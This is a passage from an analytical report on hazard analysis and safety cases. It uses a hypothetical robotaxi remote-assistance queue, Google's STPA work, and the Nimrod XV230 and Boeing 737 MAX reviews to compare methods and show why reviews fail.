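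To find such scenarios, Klein and his co-authors recommend choosing one unsafe action and one piece of feedback. The analysts first assume the feedback is correct and ask the system's experts how the action could happen anyway. Then they assume the feedback is wrong and ask how it could be wrong. "Why would the manager leave 800 cars in service despite a screen showing 200 of them waiting?" is easier to answer than "What could go wrong?"

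One of Google's own outages resembled the scenario with the misleading screen. Google runs a program that reduces the computing quota of any internal service that consistently uses less than its share. In 2021 this program received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low. It calculated correctly from that figure and scheduled a cut. The designers had built in a delay of several weeks so that somebody could step in, but the system never notified anyone of the pending cut. When the cut took effect, it caused a significant outage.

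### How fleet growth creates a queue

Whether the agents can keep up is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that in a large blackout each of the 800 cars meets 6 dark signals an hour. From small outages, the company expects its cars to ask for help at 5 per cent of them:

800 × 6 × 0.05 = 240 requests an hour

The 20 agents can each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total, which appears to leave plenty of spare capacity. That capacity would shrink if a larger share of signals prompted a request, which could happen if, for example, the junctions were more crowded than in a small outage.

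| Cars | Share of dark signals that prompt a request | Requests an hour | Cars waiting after an hour | Wait for the last car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 5% | 240 | 0 | none |
| 800 | 20% | 960 | 0 | none |
| 800 | 30% | 1,440 | 240 | 12 minutes |
| 1,600 | 20% | 1,920 | 720 | 36 minutes |

At 30 per cent, the cars send 240 more requests an hour than the agents can answer. After an hour, 240 cars are waiting, and the last of them waits 12 minutes because the agents answer 20 requests a minute.

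This calculation is rough because it assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, whereas waiting cars send no new ones. If nothing else changed, the smaller fleet's queue would therefore level off at about 133 cars, each waiting nearly 7 minutes, and the larger fleet's at 600 cars, each waiting half an hour. But a jam could make the junctions harder to judge and the agents slower. Requests also come in bunches, so short queues can form even when the agents have enough capacity on average.

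The agents fall behind when more than 25 per cent of dark signals prompt a request in a fleet of 800 cars, or more than 12.5 per cent in a fleet of 1,600. If the share reaches 20 per cent during a blackout, the agents can keep up with the smaller fleet, but the larger one causes a jam, even though the cars, software and agents are the same.

The company would not notice this in daily operation. If it doubled its fleet and the share stayed at 5 per cent, the cars would send 480 requests an hour and the agents would still be idle more than half the time. Fleet growth should therefore trigger a review even if nobody has changed the software or the service area. If the company wants to be ready for a share of 20 per cent, it should hold the review before the fleet exceeds 1,000 cars, the most that 20 agents can handle at that share.

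### A constraint, an owner and an indicator

The analysis is useful only if somebody acts on it. For example, the scenario in which the queue doesn't show in the average answer time leads to a safety constraint, a condition the system has to meet to stay out of a hazard. The constraint is that fleet operations must not keep more cars in service than the agents on duty can help when 30 per cent of dark signals prompt a request. Under this rule, 20 agents can support 666 cars, and the company needs 24 agents to run all 800.

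The head of fleet operations should own the constraint, because that person can both call in agents and withdraw cars. The head of remote assistance would be the more obvious choice, but that person could see the queue growing and have no authority to take cars off the road.

A suitable indicator is how long the longest-waiting car has been waiting. Unlike the average, it rises as soon as the agents fall behind. When it reaches two minutes, the point at which California counts a stop as a stoppage event, about 40 cars are waiting. Fleet operations then accepts no new passengers and starts to withdraw cars. The 800-car fleet would reach this point about ten minutes after the share rises to 30 per cent. The 1,600-car fleet would reach it in under four minutes at a share of only 20 per cent, leaving its managers less time to react. That fleet may need software that withdraws cars automatically,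 and the analysts would then have to add the software to the control structure and examine its commands.

The safety case should list the 30 per cent figure as an assumption. If the company measures a higher share, even in a small, harmless outage, the head of fleet operations should reopen the case.

### What a part-by-part analysis would find

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) is a much older method, which engineers were using on military technology in the 1940s. Analysts list the parts of a system, ask how each can fail, and trace the effects. They usually also rate each failure by its severity, its likelihood and how hard it is to detect.

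For the fleet, an FMEA would list dirty camera lenses, lost data connections, crashed workstations and a breakdown of the server that assigns requests to agents. A broken server could strand every car that needs help, and a second server might prevent that. The FMEA's ratings also help the company decide what to fix first, whereas STPA doesn't produce probabilities.

But an FMEA could easily miss the queue, because no part is broken. While 240 cars wait, every camera detects the dark lights, every connection works, and every agent answers one request a minute. A good team might well list "agent answers late" as a failure, but it would trace the effect on only one car and perhaps recommend faster agents. To find the jam, somebody has to ask what could make hundreds of answers late at once. The cause is the combination of the number of cars, the number of agents and the rule about asking for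 confirmation.

Klein and his co-authors describe a flaw of this kind in software that publishes road closures on Google Maps. The software receives a list of closures from an outside source, compares it with the previous list and sends only the changes to the map. Suppose 25th Street is new on the list, but the change never reaches the map. When the next list arrives, 25th Street is on both lists, so the software detects no change and doesn't resend the closure. The map keeps showing the closed street as open. The software relied on the previous list always matching the map. Testing the comparison by itself would not have revealed the flaw, because the comparison worked correctly. Google's engineers found the flaw with STPA and fixed it before it caused an incident.

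It is harder to say how often STPA does better than older methods. The *STPA Primer*, written by the method's developers, states that hardly any traditional techniques have been scientifically evaluated, and that many experiments have compared them with STPA. But the developers are promoting STPA, and a team that takes up a new method may do better simply because it is more motivated.

### The objection from hindsight

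A queue is easy to find after reading about one. The engineering blog Entropic Thoughts discusses this problem using an outage at Amazon's cloud service. Someone had remarked that the flaw behind the outage "sounds obvious" and that it was surprising nobody had caught it. The blogger replies that almost every flaw looks obvious once somebody has explained it, and that it is hard to know where to look beforehand.

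The objection applies to the example of the fleet, which examines confirmation requests because these caused trouble in San Francisco. What one can check is whether the information was available before the blackout:

- **The queue:** An analyst needed the number of cars, the number of agents, the time per answer and the rule about confirmation. Waymo had all of these. Nobody could know how many requests a citywide blackout would produce, but nobody had to. The limit of 25 per cent in the example follows from the other figures, and an analyst can then ask whether a blackout might exceed it.
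- **The hotline:** Waymo's line for first responders had already failed the city during an emergency in June 2025.
- **The depots:** Waymo could have asked its own facilities staff what would happen to the depots if the power failed.

Other hazards would have been much harder to find. An analyst could hardly have predicted that requests would surge about five hours after the first signals went dark. If the system that assigned requests to agents slowed down under the load, as Smith suspected, Waymo would have needed a test with hundreds of simultaneous requests to discover it.

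Analysts could have had the information and still missed the problem, so the method needs to be tested with analysts who don't know the answer. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports such a test. Specialists from the US, European and Brazilian aviation authorities, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard safety assessments. The organisers told them only afterwards which problems had come to light in operation. The specialists had found real flaws in designs, requirements and procedures that independent teams using existing methods had overlooked.

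This answers much, but not all, of the objection. The organisers chose systems with known problems, so the exercise provides little evidence of how many false alarms STPA would produce on a sound system. The conclusions also rely heavily on participants' judgement in surveys and discussions, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook.

### Who has to take part

The analysis depends on good answers to the analysts' questions, and no single group knows the whole system. Rismani and her co-authors tried STPA on three AI systems and turned what they learned into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

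| AI system | Who acts on its output | Where the analysts got their information |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression that predicts sepsis in premature babies (Netherlands) | A clinician, who makes the final decision | A meeting with the developer and a data scientist, and a published paper |
| Reinforcement learning that sets insulin doses (Canada) | An artificial pancreas, with no person in between | Monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months |
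| Text-to-image models for drawing storyboards | An artist, who uses the model as a tool | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants |

They found that the steps of STPA work for all three, but that analysts have to adapt them to systems whose inner workings are opaque, whose capabilities are uncertain or whose outputs are complex. These difficulties vary with the type of AI. For example, it is much easier to explain how a linear regression reaches its result than how an image generator does. They also report that the method helped them see how separate small issues add up to a hazard, and trace each harm to someone who could prevent it.

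Rismani and her colleagues judged the usefulness of analyses they had carried out themselves, so the cases show that STPA can work on AI systems but not that it works better than other methods. For the two medical systems, they mainly consulted developers and researchers, but nurses might know other reasons why a sepsis warning goes unanswered.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in a Dutch city in which people outside the development team played a central part. The city publishes a register of the algorithms it uses. One entry describes Avola, a program that applies the rules for welfare benefits and advises the caseworkers who decide on applications. The register lists Avola's data, legal basis and complaints procedure, and notes that the city has assessed its effects on privacy and fundamental rights.

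The researchers asked eight people to map the system around Avola: municipal staff, ombudsmen who mediate between residents and the city, and members of civil society organisations. They then used the maps for an STPA. The participants helped identify hazards that the register alone did not reveal, including wrongly denied benefits, a decline in the system's performance and residents being unable to contest a wrong decision.

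The study was small, covering one program and eight people, none of whom were Avola's developers or had applied for benefits. It compared the participants' knowledge with a public register rather than with an analysis by safety engineers, so it cannot show how much outsiders add to what experts would find on their own. But it does show how little a reviewer can learn from even a fairly detailed official description. For the robotaxi fleet, the equivalent of the ombudsman is a dispatcher who has spent an hour on hold, or a firefighter who has had to move a robotaxi. A review that relied on the company's documents would probably miss what they know.

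### What it costs

The fleet's control structure has five controllers with two commands each. Each of the ten commands can be unsafe in four ways, and analysts must check each of those 40 possibilities in four places (the controller, the feedback, the path of the command and the controlled process). That makes 160 questions, which would take about 27 hours at ten minutes each, or 107 person-hours if four people attend throughout. Analysts can skip many questions that make no sense, but a real fleet has many more commands.

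The figures that Google's engineers have published are of a similar size, although they cover very different tasks:

- Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, cites a 2021 account of Google's pilot study. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months. According to that account, the analysis "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if Google had done it beforehand.
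- The USENIX article speaks of engineer-weeks per analysis and of hundreds of scenarios found in some of Google's most complex systems.
- For the road closures, Klein and his co-authors give 26 hours of engineers' time, compared with months to deal with such flaws after launch.
- In *STPA for program management* (2025), two facilitators and the owner of a training programme on generative AI met for about an hour a week over four months, some 50 hours of work in all.

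This effort is small compared with the harm from a major outage or an evening of jammed city streets. But the claim about the four incidents is a judgement made after they happened, so it suffers from the same hindsight as the fleet example. The other figures come from engineers who use and teach the method, and exclude the time needed to learn it.

Learning STPA seems to be the harder part. Holthaus writes that newcomers need guidance from someone with experience. Only about half of the people who registered for Google's first three-day workshop on the full method turned up, and most people who have attended the workshop never tried STPA on their own system. Google has since made shorter tutorials and is building a self-paced course that people can take while they analyse their software. Even so, Klein, Barroso and Holthaus report in *STPA for Software Workshop* that over five years one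 engineer has applied STPA and a related method for investigating accidents to dozens of critical systems at Google, so a company can evidently get a lot of use out of a few trained people, although it then depends on them.

Some companies may also prefer not to know about hazards in their systems. The aviation specialists told Thomas and Van Houdt that manufacturers are very reluctant to bring better methods to regulators who have not adopted them, because newly discovered concerns could delay certification. Similarly, a robotaxi company that finds the queue through its own analysis might have to explain it to the regulator while a competitor that never looked gets its permit. A regulator could remove this disadvantage by requiring every company to do the analysis.

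### What the analysts can still miss

STPA cannot guarantee the "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss" that Klein and his co-authors describe as its result. The four ways in which a command can be unsafe cover any command, but there is no limit to the contexts in which a command might be given, and the analysts have to think of those contexts themselves. In *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, an episode of Google's podcast The Prodcast, two of the company's engineers accordingly describe STPA as a process driven by people.

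The results also depend heavily on how the analysts draw the control structure. If they put fleet operations and the remote agents into one box called "the company", the diagram won't show the missing feedback between the two. Splitting every team into its members would make the analysis too large to finish. Holthaus found that choosing the right level of detail was one of the hardest things to teach in a two-day workshop.

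AI adds to the difficulty because analysts cannot list the situations in which the car's software will request help six times as often as usual. They can still analyze what would happen if it did.

Shared control is another weak point. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) provide STPA-based prompts to help analysts find causes specific to AI. They say the prompts do not yet fully address systems with several AI agents, no single controller, or a controller that combines a person and an AI. A robotaxi that asks a human agent for confirmation is arguably such a combination, and two competing fleets on the same street have no common controller below the regulator.

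Finally, the analysts examine only the commands they have put in the diagram. The fleet's control structure has no box for the crews who tow away stuck cars. They could answer all 160 questions without examining the order that sends these crews out, so they might not discover that the crews can get stuck in the same traffic as the cars, as tow trucks in San Francisco did on 4 July 2026.

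## The Nimrod and the Boeing 737 MAX: two safety reviews that failed

The Royal Air Force's Nimrod had a complete safety case with an independent adviser's approval, and the Boeing 737 MAX had a certificate from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Neither aircraft used AI, but this report includes them because official inquiries read the files and questioned the people involved, so outsiders know in some detail how the safety reviews went wrong. No such record is public for the audits that Waymo passed before the San Francisco blackout.

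### The fire on Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a fire broke out in the lower fuselage of Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan, after the aircraft refuelled in the air. The crew could not reach the fire, and no automatic extinguisher covered that part of the aircraft. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, and XV230 was the first to enter service, in October 1969.

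The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave published *The Nimrod Review*, the report of his independent inquiry, on 28 October 2009. In its executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a duct carrying hot air from the engines. The manufacturers created this danger in three steps. They fitted the duct in about 1969, connected an extra air-conditioning unit to it in about 1979, and added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. This equipment added a new source of fuel, but leaking fuel could already have reached the duct, which ran at about 400 degrees. Haddon-Cave considered a leaking fuel coupling the second most likely source of the fuel that burned.

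### One safety case, three organisations

In September 2002, new regulations made safety cases compulsory for British military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun the year before and continued until 2005. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, which included deciding how to handle the hazards BAE had not resolved. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, served as independent adviser.

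BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Some were both, including Hazard H73, the risk of a fire from the hot duct. Many of the open entries contained only a vague recommendation for further work.

| Organisation | What it was supposed to do | What Haddon-Cave found |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Identify and assess the hazards | It rushed the work and made many errors. At handover meetings in 2004 it gave the impression that the task was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. |
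| Ministry of Defence team | Manage the project, check BAE's work and settle the remaining hazards | It put a relatively junior person in charge without adequate supervision and did not read BAE's reports carefully. It later rated H73 "Tolerable". |
| QinetiQ | Give independent advice | It never clarified its role, sent someone who was poorly briefed to the critical handover meeting, and signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports. |

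QinetiQ had not written the safety case, so it was free to tell the ministry that the case was unfinished. This independence was not enough, because its staff had not done the reading they needed to find the problems. Their approval made matters worse by giving the ministry a reason to believe that somebody had checked the work.

Checks by three organisations can offer strong protection only if the organisations don't all make the same mistake. Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Engineers would call this belief a common cause, because it weakened all three checks at once.

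The people most likely to challenge the belief were the staff at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base. Haddon-Cave recalled in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that none of them had helped to write the safety case and very few knew it existed. The fleet had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and the people who maintained and flew it were well placed to explain what a leak near the hot duct could do.

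Cost-cutting also distracted the ministry while the safety case was in progress. According to *The Nimrod Review*, the organisation responsible for supporting military equipment was trying to cut its costs by 20 per cent in five years. A 1998 report had already warned of too few staff and declining experience in the Nimrod force. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have alerted everyone to the danger.

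BAE first responded to Haddon-Cave's report by saying that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This claim has some basis, because nearby enemy forces had cut short the examination of the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared. But the uncertainty is mostly about where the fuel came from. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited it, and a competent assessment of H73 would have dealt with the duct whatever the source of the fuel. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, BAE apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in its internal procedures during the safety review.

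### How MCAS gained power

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. Boeing had fitted more efficient engines and changed the airframe. In certain manoeuvres the aircraft did not handle as the regulations require, so Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface on the tail.

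Lion Air flight 610 crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, as did Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The FAA then asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. A former head of the US National Transportation Safety Board chaired the panel, and its 28 other members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The panel published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

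MCAS depended on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A small vane on each side of the nose measures it. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. That version acted only if the angle of attack and the force of the turn were both high, so one faulty vane could not set it off in straight flight.

During the test flights, Boeing found that the aircraft also handled unacceptably when close to a stall at low speed, and extended MCAS to cover this. Slow, straight flight produces no extra force from a turn, so Boeing stopped requiring that force and left the angle of attack as the critical signal. It also raised the limit on a single command from 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement to about 2.5, because the tail has less effect at low speed. The panel's chairman wrote that MCAS had evolved from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive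 system".

The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that vane gave a falsely high reading, the software would push the nose down in normal flight, as seems to have happened in both accidents. Like the thermostat with the lamp under it, MCAS would be following its rule correctly from a false reading. If the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS could reset itself and push the nose down again. In its review of Boeing's repairs, the FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second.

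### Why nobody reviewed the vane

When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, FAA rules require it to reassess the parts it has changed and the parts those changes affect. The vanes fell outside this review because they were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them. But MCAS could not work correctly unless the vane did, so the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended adding "areas affecting a change" to the rule.

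The panel agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for modified products. It considered the rules effective for separate changes but inadequate for assessing the changes' cumulative effects, how systems work together and how people respond. Boeing had presented most of its risk analyses one change or subsystem at a time, and the documents submitted to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. The safety assessments were not consistently updated as the design changed.

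One of the calculations also had a weakness. The safety assessment rated a certain MCAS failure as "hazardous", which meant that its probability had to be at most one in ten million. The analysts multiplied the probability that the system would fail by one in a thousand, a figure for the chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

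With this credit, the system could fail a thousand times as often and still meet the target. The panel objected that the factor of one in a thousand was meant for choosing flight tests, and that using it this way was not standard industry practice. The multiplication also makes sense only if the failure does no serious harm in the rest of the range.

### The four-second pilot

Boeing relied on pilots to counter a false MCAS command. FAA guidance for test flights commonly allows a pilot one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. Manufacturers seem to have assumed the same times for airline pilots. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move it 1.08 degrees, which a pilot was supposed to overcome without difficulty.

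But the extended version could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. A pilot who needed ten seconds to understand the problem would therefore face more than twice the movement assumed in the calculation. If the pilots then switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, they would have to turn a wheel by hand, which the panel noted becomes harder the faster the aircraft flies and the further the stabiliser has moved.

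The panel found no studies to support the FAA's figures. The three-second figure dates back decades, to a time when crews watched the autopilot constantly. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer to respond than the guidance assumes, even when they expected the event. Some private pilots in FAA studies needed minutes. A test pilot knows which malfunction is coming and how to respond, but an airline pilot may be dealing with several alarms at once and has no reason to suspect a function the manual doesn't mention. Manufacturers had to justify their assumption only if they allowed less than one second for recognition, so they had little reason to find out whether one second was enough.

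Assuming that pilots would respond within four seconds might have been tolerable for the milder version of MCAS. When Boeing made the function more powerful, somebody needed to reassess what would happen if pilots responded more slowly. The panel found that Boeing had never identified MCAS as needing extra scrutiny for human factors, and so had designed no tests of how crews would cope with it. Waymo had made a similar assumption about how quickly its remote agents would answer.

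### Delegated certification

The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees decide, on the agency's behalf, whether a design complies with the regulations. This is called delegated certification, and most aviation authorities do something similar because manufacturers employ many of the experts. An FAA office supervised Boeing's delegates and made the decisions that the agency had not delegated.

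For the MAX, this office delegated a high percentage of the decisions. The panel did not object to that, provided the FAA is sufficiently involved, but it concluded that the office may have had too few specialists on the project and that some of its engineers had limited experience with key technical aspects of the aircraft. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for checking it were adequate. The panel also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

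FAA staff received information about MCAS in fragments, which went to groups that had little contact with each other. A description of MCAS also disappeared from the draft flight crew manual during certification. As a result, the FAA board that decides how much training pilots need did not fully know about MCAS and could not judge whether pilots needed training for it.

MCAS used the stabiliser to change how the pilot's controls felt, a use that regulators had not anticipated when they wrote the rules. The panel believed that FAA engineers with the full details would probably have demanded a formal paper on the question, and that the paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the smaller tail surface with which pilots raise the nose. The panel made this judgement in hindsight, but any engineer with the complete design could have raised the question at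 the time.

The Democratic majority's staff on the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reached harsher conclusions in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The report's main themes included pressure to produce the aircraft quickly, faulty assumptions, a culture of concealment, and conflicts of interest among the people who represented the FAA inside Boeing, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The staff wrote that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

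The two inquiries differ on why the FAA had incomplete information. If bureaucracy fragmented the information, the FAA needs someone responsible for putting it together. If Boeing withheld it, the FAA needs a right to the information and penalties for concealment. Both explanations may be partly true. The international panel worked mainly from certification documents and briefings by FAA and Boeing staff, which are good sources for finding gaps in a procedure. The committee also had testimony from whistleblowers, who are more likely to know about pressure and concealment but may have grievances.

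Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addresses both explanations:

- **Disclosure:** Manufacturers of airliners must give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can alter the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew.
- **Assumptions about pilots:** The FAA may not delegate decisions about critical design features until it has reviewed and validated the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond.
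- **Delegates:** The FAA approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, and the law prohibits their employers from interfering with their work.
- **Changes during development:** The FAA must set milestones at which it checks whether changes to a system have made it new or unusual enough to need closer attention.

The milestones come closest to addressing the problem with MCAS, which became dangerous after its first assessments. They still depend on the FAA having engineers who can recognise a significant change.

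### Two different failures

Haddon-Cave criticized the Nimrod review as a paper exercise. The aircraft had not changed in the relevant respects since about 1989, and the hazard was on the list, but the independent adviser approved the list without reading the reports behind it. Engineers at Boeing and the FAA examined the MAX's design in detail, but the design then changed, and much of their work no longer described the aircraft that the airlines received.

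A remedy for one of these failures may do little about the other:

| Remedy | Nimrod | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Require the assessor to read every unresolved hazard before signing | The assessor would have seen that H73 was open and unclassified. | Of limited use, because the assessments were not kept in step with the more powerful MCAS. |
| Repeat the review when the design changes | Of limited use, because the dangerous changes were older than the safety case. | Reviewers would have had to reconsider the single vane and the four seconds. |
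| Repeat the review after a serious incident | The ruptured duct on XV227 came almost two years before the fire. | Too late for the first crash, but there were four months before the second. |
| Involve the people who operate the system | Maintenance crews could have described the fuel leaks. | Airline pilots could have disputed the four seconds. |

The third remedy, a review after an incident, has to cover the system's design as well as the instructions to the people who are supposed to step in when it fails. Within ten days of the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual that told crews how to deal with a stabiliser moving on its own, but it left MCAS in service with one sensor.

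AI controllers are open to both failures. TÜV SÜD's audit of how Waymo manages its safety case was largely a review of process, and a process review can miss a hazard that is already on file. Waymo's fleet also grew after the early decisions about remote assistance, as MCAS grew after its first assessments. British nuclear sites have formal rules for when a change calls for a new review.

### The problem of confirmation bias

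Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer behind STPA, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. Engineers who are asked to argue that an aircraft is safe will naturally collect reasons to think so. Engineers using STPA start instead by asking how the system could cause harm.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, a 2025 guide, calls Leveson probably the most prominent critic of safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply in *Safety Cases* that some criticisms rest on false premises, such as that engineers write a safety case only after finishing the system. But they consider confirmation bias a credible objection. All three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated.

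The Nimrod fits Leveson's criticism well. Haddon-Cave described military safety cases as self-fulfilling prophecies, whose writers argue that an aircraft is safe instead of examining what could make it unsafe. But bias can't explain everything that went wrong. QinetiQ's staff had not read BAE's reports, so their expectations could not have led them to misjudge the contents.

The MAX also shows that abolishing safety cases would not remove the problem. Boeing's main task in certification was to show that it complied with regulations. The Joint Authorities Technical Review met Boeing engineers who described this process as satisfying individual requirements, and who did not necessarily understand the safety reasons behind them. An engineer who wants to satisfy a requirement has much the same incentive to look for favourable evidence as one who wants to complete a safety argument.

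### Haddon-Cave's "Risk Cases"

Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases, and in a 2017 speech he called them invaluable when used properly. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases", so that authors would start from the risks instead of assuming safety. He took up a suggestion from two safety engineers at York, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that a case should argue "the risks are controlled" rather than "the system is safe". An author who has to show that the risks are controlled must name each risk and its control, and will notice when a control is missing.

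He also proposed that the armed forces and their regulator write the safety case themselves instead of paying industry to do it, and that front-line crews have a major role. Each aircraft should have one short document, used throughout its life, with a single register of risks. He complained that consultants sometimes padded safety cases to justify their invoices, and that trivial hazards got as much space as catastrophic ones.

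Similar complaints had come up before the Nimrod fire, at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to follow paper trails without checking what was happening in practice, and that they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. An organisation can therefore know about the problem for years without correcting it.

Some of the reforms were adopted. Military aviation gained a regulator, and *5 Years On From The Haddon-Cave Report* (Toy, 2014) reported that the government had considered all 84 recommendations. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC*, a manual for writing safety cases, has a chapter on pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors has an appendix on the same lessons. The new name for safety cases was less successful, as the military manual still uses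 the old one.

Crews and maintainers who write the case in-house know the aircraft better than a consultant does, but they may have become used to its faults. Haddon-Cave noted that people had come to regard the Nimrod's fuel leaks as normal. A case written by insiders still needs an outsider to challenge it, which is probably why he made independence one of the principles of the new system.

### Recording the doubts

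Defeaters, the recorded doubts about a safety case described earlier, are part of Bloomfield and Rushby's wider approach, Assurance 2.0. It aims for a case that no credible new information would overturn. The people writing the case break the argument into a few simple kinds of step, state why each step is valid, and search for reasons why it might fail. To counter confirmation bias, they also ask how well each piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Evidence that would look almost the same if the claim were false deserves little weight, however much of it there is.

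Thirty years of service, like the Nimrod's, can be weak evidence that an aircraft has no hidden flaw. Suppose a flaw would destroy one aircraft in the fleet every 40 years on average. The probability of getting through 30 years without such a loss is then e^(−30/40), or about 47 per cent. Without the flaw it is 100 per cent, so the clean record is only about twice as likely if the aircraft is sound. A reviewer who initially put the probability of the flaw at 50 per cent should still put it at about 32 per cent after seeing that record.

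The evidence about refuelling was weaker still, because in 2004 the permanent equipment was only about 15 years old. At the same assumed rate, the probability of no loss over that period is 69 per cent, so the absence of a loss would lower the reviewer's estimate only from 50 to 41 per cent. The engineers who considered the Nimrod safe anyway were far too reassured by its history.

For MCAS, a reviewer could have attached a doubt to the claim that pilots respond in time, such as "an airline pilot may need more than four seconds". To remove the doubt, Boeing would have had to supply evidence from pilots who were not expecting the failure. If Boeing then increased the stabilizer movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, the reviewer could see which claims depended on the old figure and reopen them.

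But recording doubts is no use if people don't take them seriously. The Nimrod's safety case contained a long list of doubts, recorded as open hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule allows somebody to accept a doubt as a remaining risk, and the ministry's team in effect did so when it rated H73 "Tolerable". A stricter rule might require the person who accepts a risk to explain the decision to an assessor who has read the evidence. Nobody could have explained that rating convincingly, because the hazard combined an ignition source, a likely supply of fuel and no means of putting out a fire.

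Assurance 2.0 also adds work, and Haddon-Cave had warned that complexity gives false comfort. He had seen diagrams of safety arguments that were yards long. A team using Assurance 2.0 could raise hundreds of trivial doubts, answer them all and still miss a serious one.

### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Habli and colleagues looked for research on whether money spent on safety cases does more good than the same money spent on other safety work, and judged the evidence "poor". The main study they found combined a review of earlier literature with interviews in which practitioners reported on their own methods. They described accounts of successful projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes". They have spent years developing the safety case method themselves, so their verdict is unlikely to come from hostility to it.

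Accidents are also too rare for a simple comparison. The letter that opened the international review of the MAX gives a rate of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. Suppose researchers followed two groups of airliners for 60 million flights each, and safety cases halved the crash rate in one group. At a normal rate of one crash per 3 million flights, they could expect 20 crashes in one group and 10 in the other. But if safety cases had no effect, chance would still divide 30 crashes at least that unevenly about one time in ten. The comparison would be even harder for new AI controllers, which are fewer and keep changing.

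Experiments are difficult too, because no company will develop the same aircraft twice, once with a safety case and once without, and many companies keep their safety cases secret. Habli and his co-authors therefore suggest observing how engineers use safety cases and testing rival explanations of what preparing them achieves. One explanation is that writing the argument helps engineers understand their system better. If so, generating the argument automatically would remove the main benefit.

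Haddon-Cave believed that a competent safety case would have saved XV230, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* cites this as support for safety cases. It is better evidence for careful hazard analysis, because any competent inspection of the hot duct and the fuel system could have found the danger, whether or not the inspectors wrote up their findings as a structured argument.

Sujan et al. (2016) reviewed safety cases in six British industries to see what healthcare could learn from them. They concluded that hospitals might do best to use safety cases to set out their risks rather than to show regulators that a service is acceptably safe.

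## Nuclear sites: review at every change and every ten years

Anyone who runs a nuclear site in Great Britain needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The licence has 36 standard conditions, which ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) reproduces in full. Most of them require the operator to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for some purpose but let it choose the technical solution. ONR can approve the arrangements and forbid changes to them. Seven of the conditions are most relevant here.

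| Condition | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| 11 | Plan for emergencies, consult every outside body whose help the plan requires, and rehearse |
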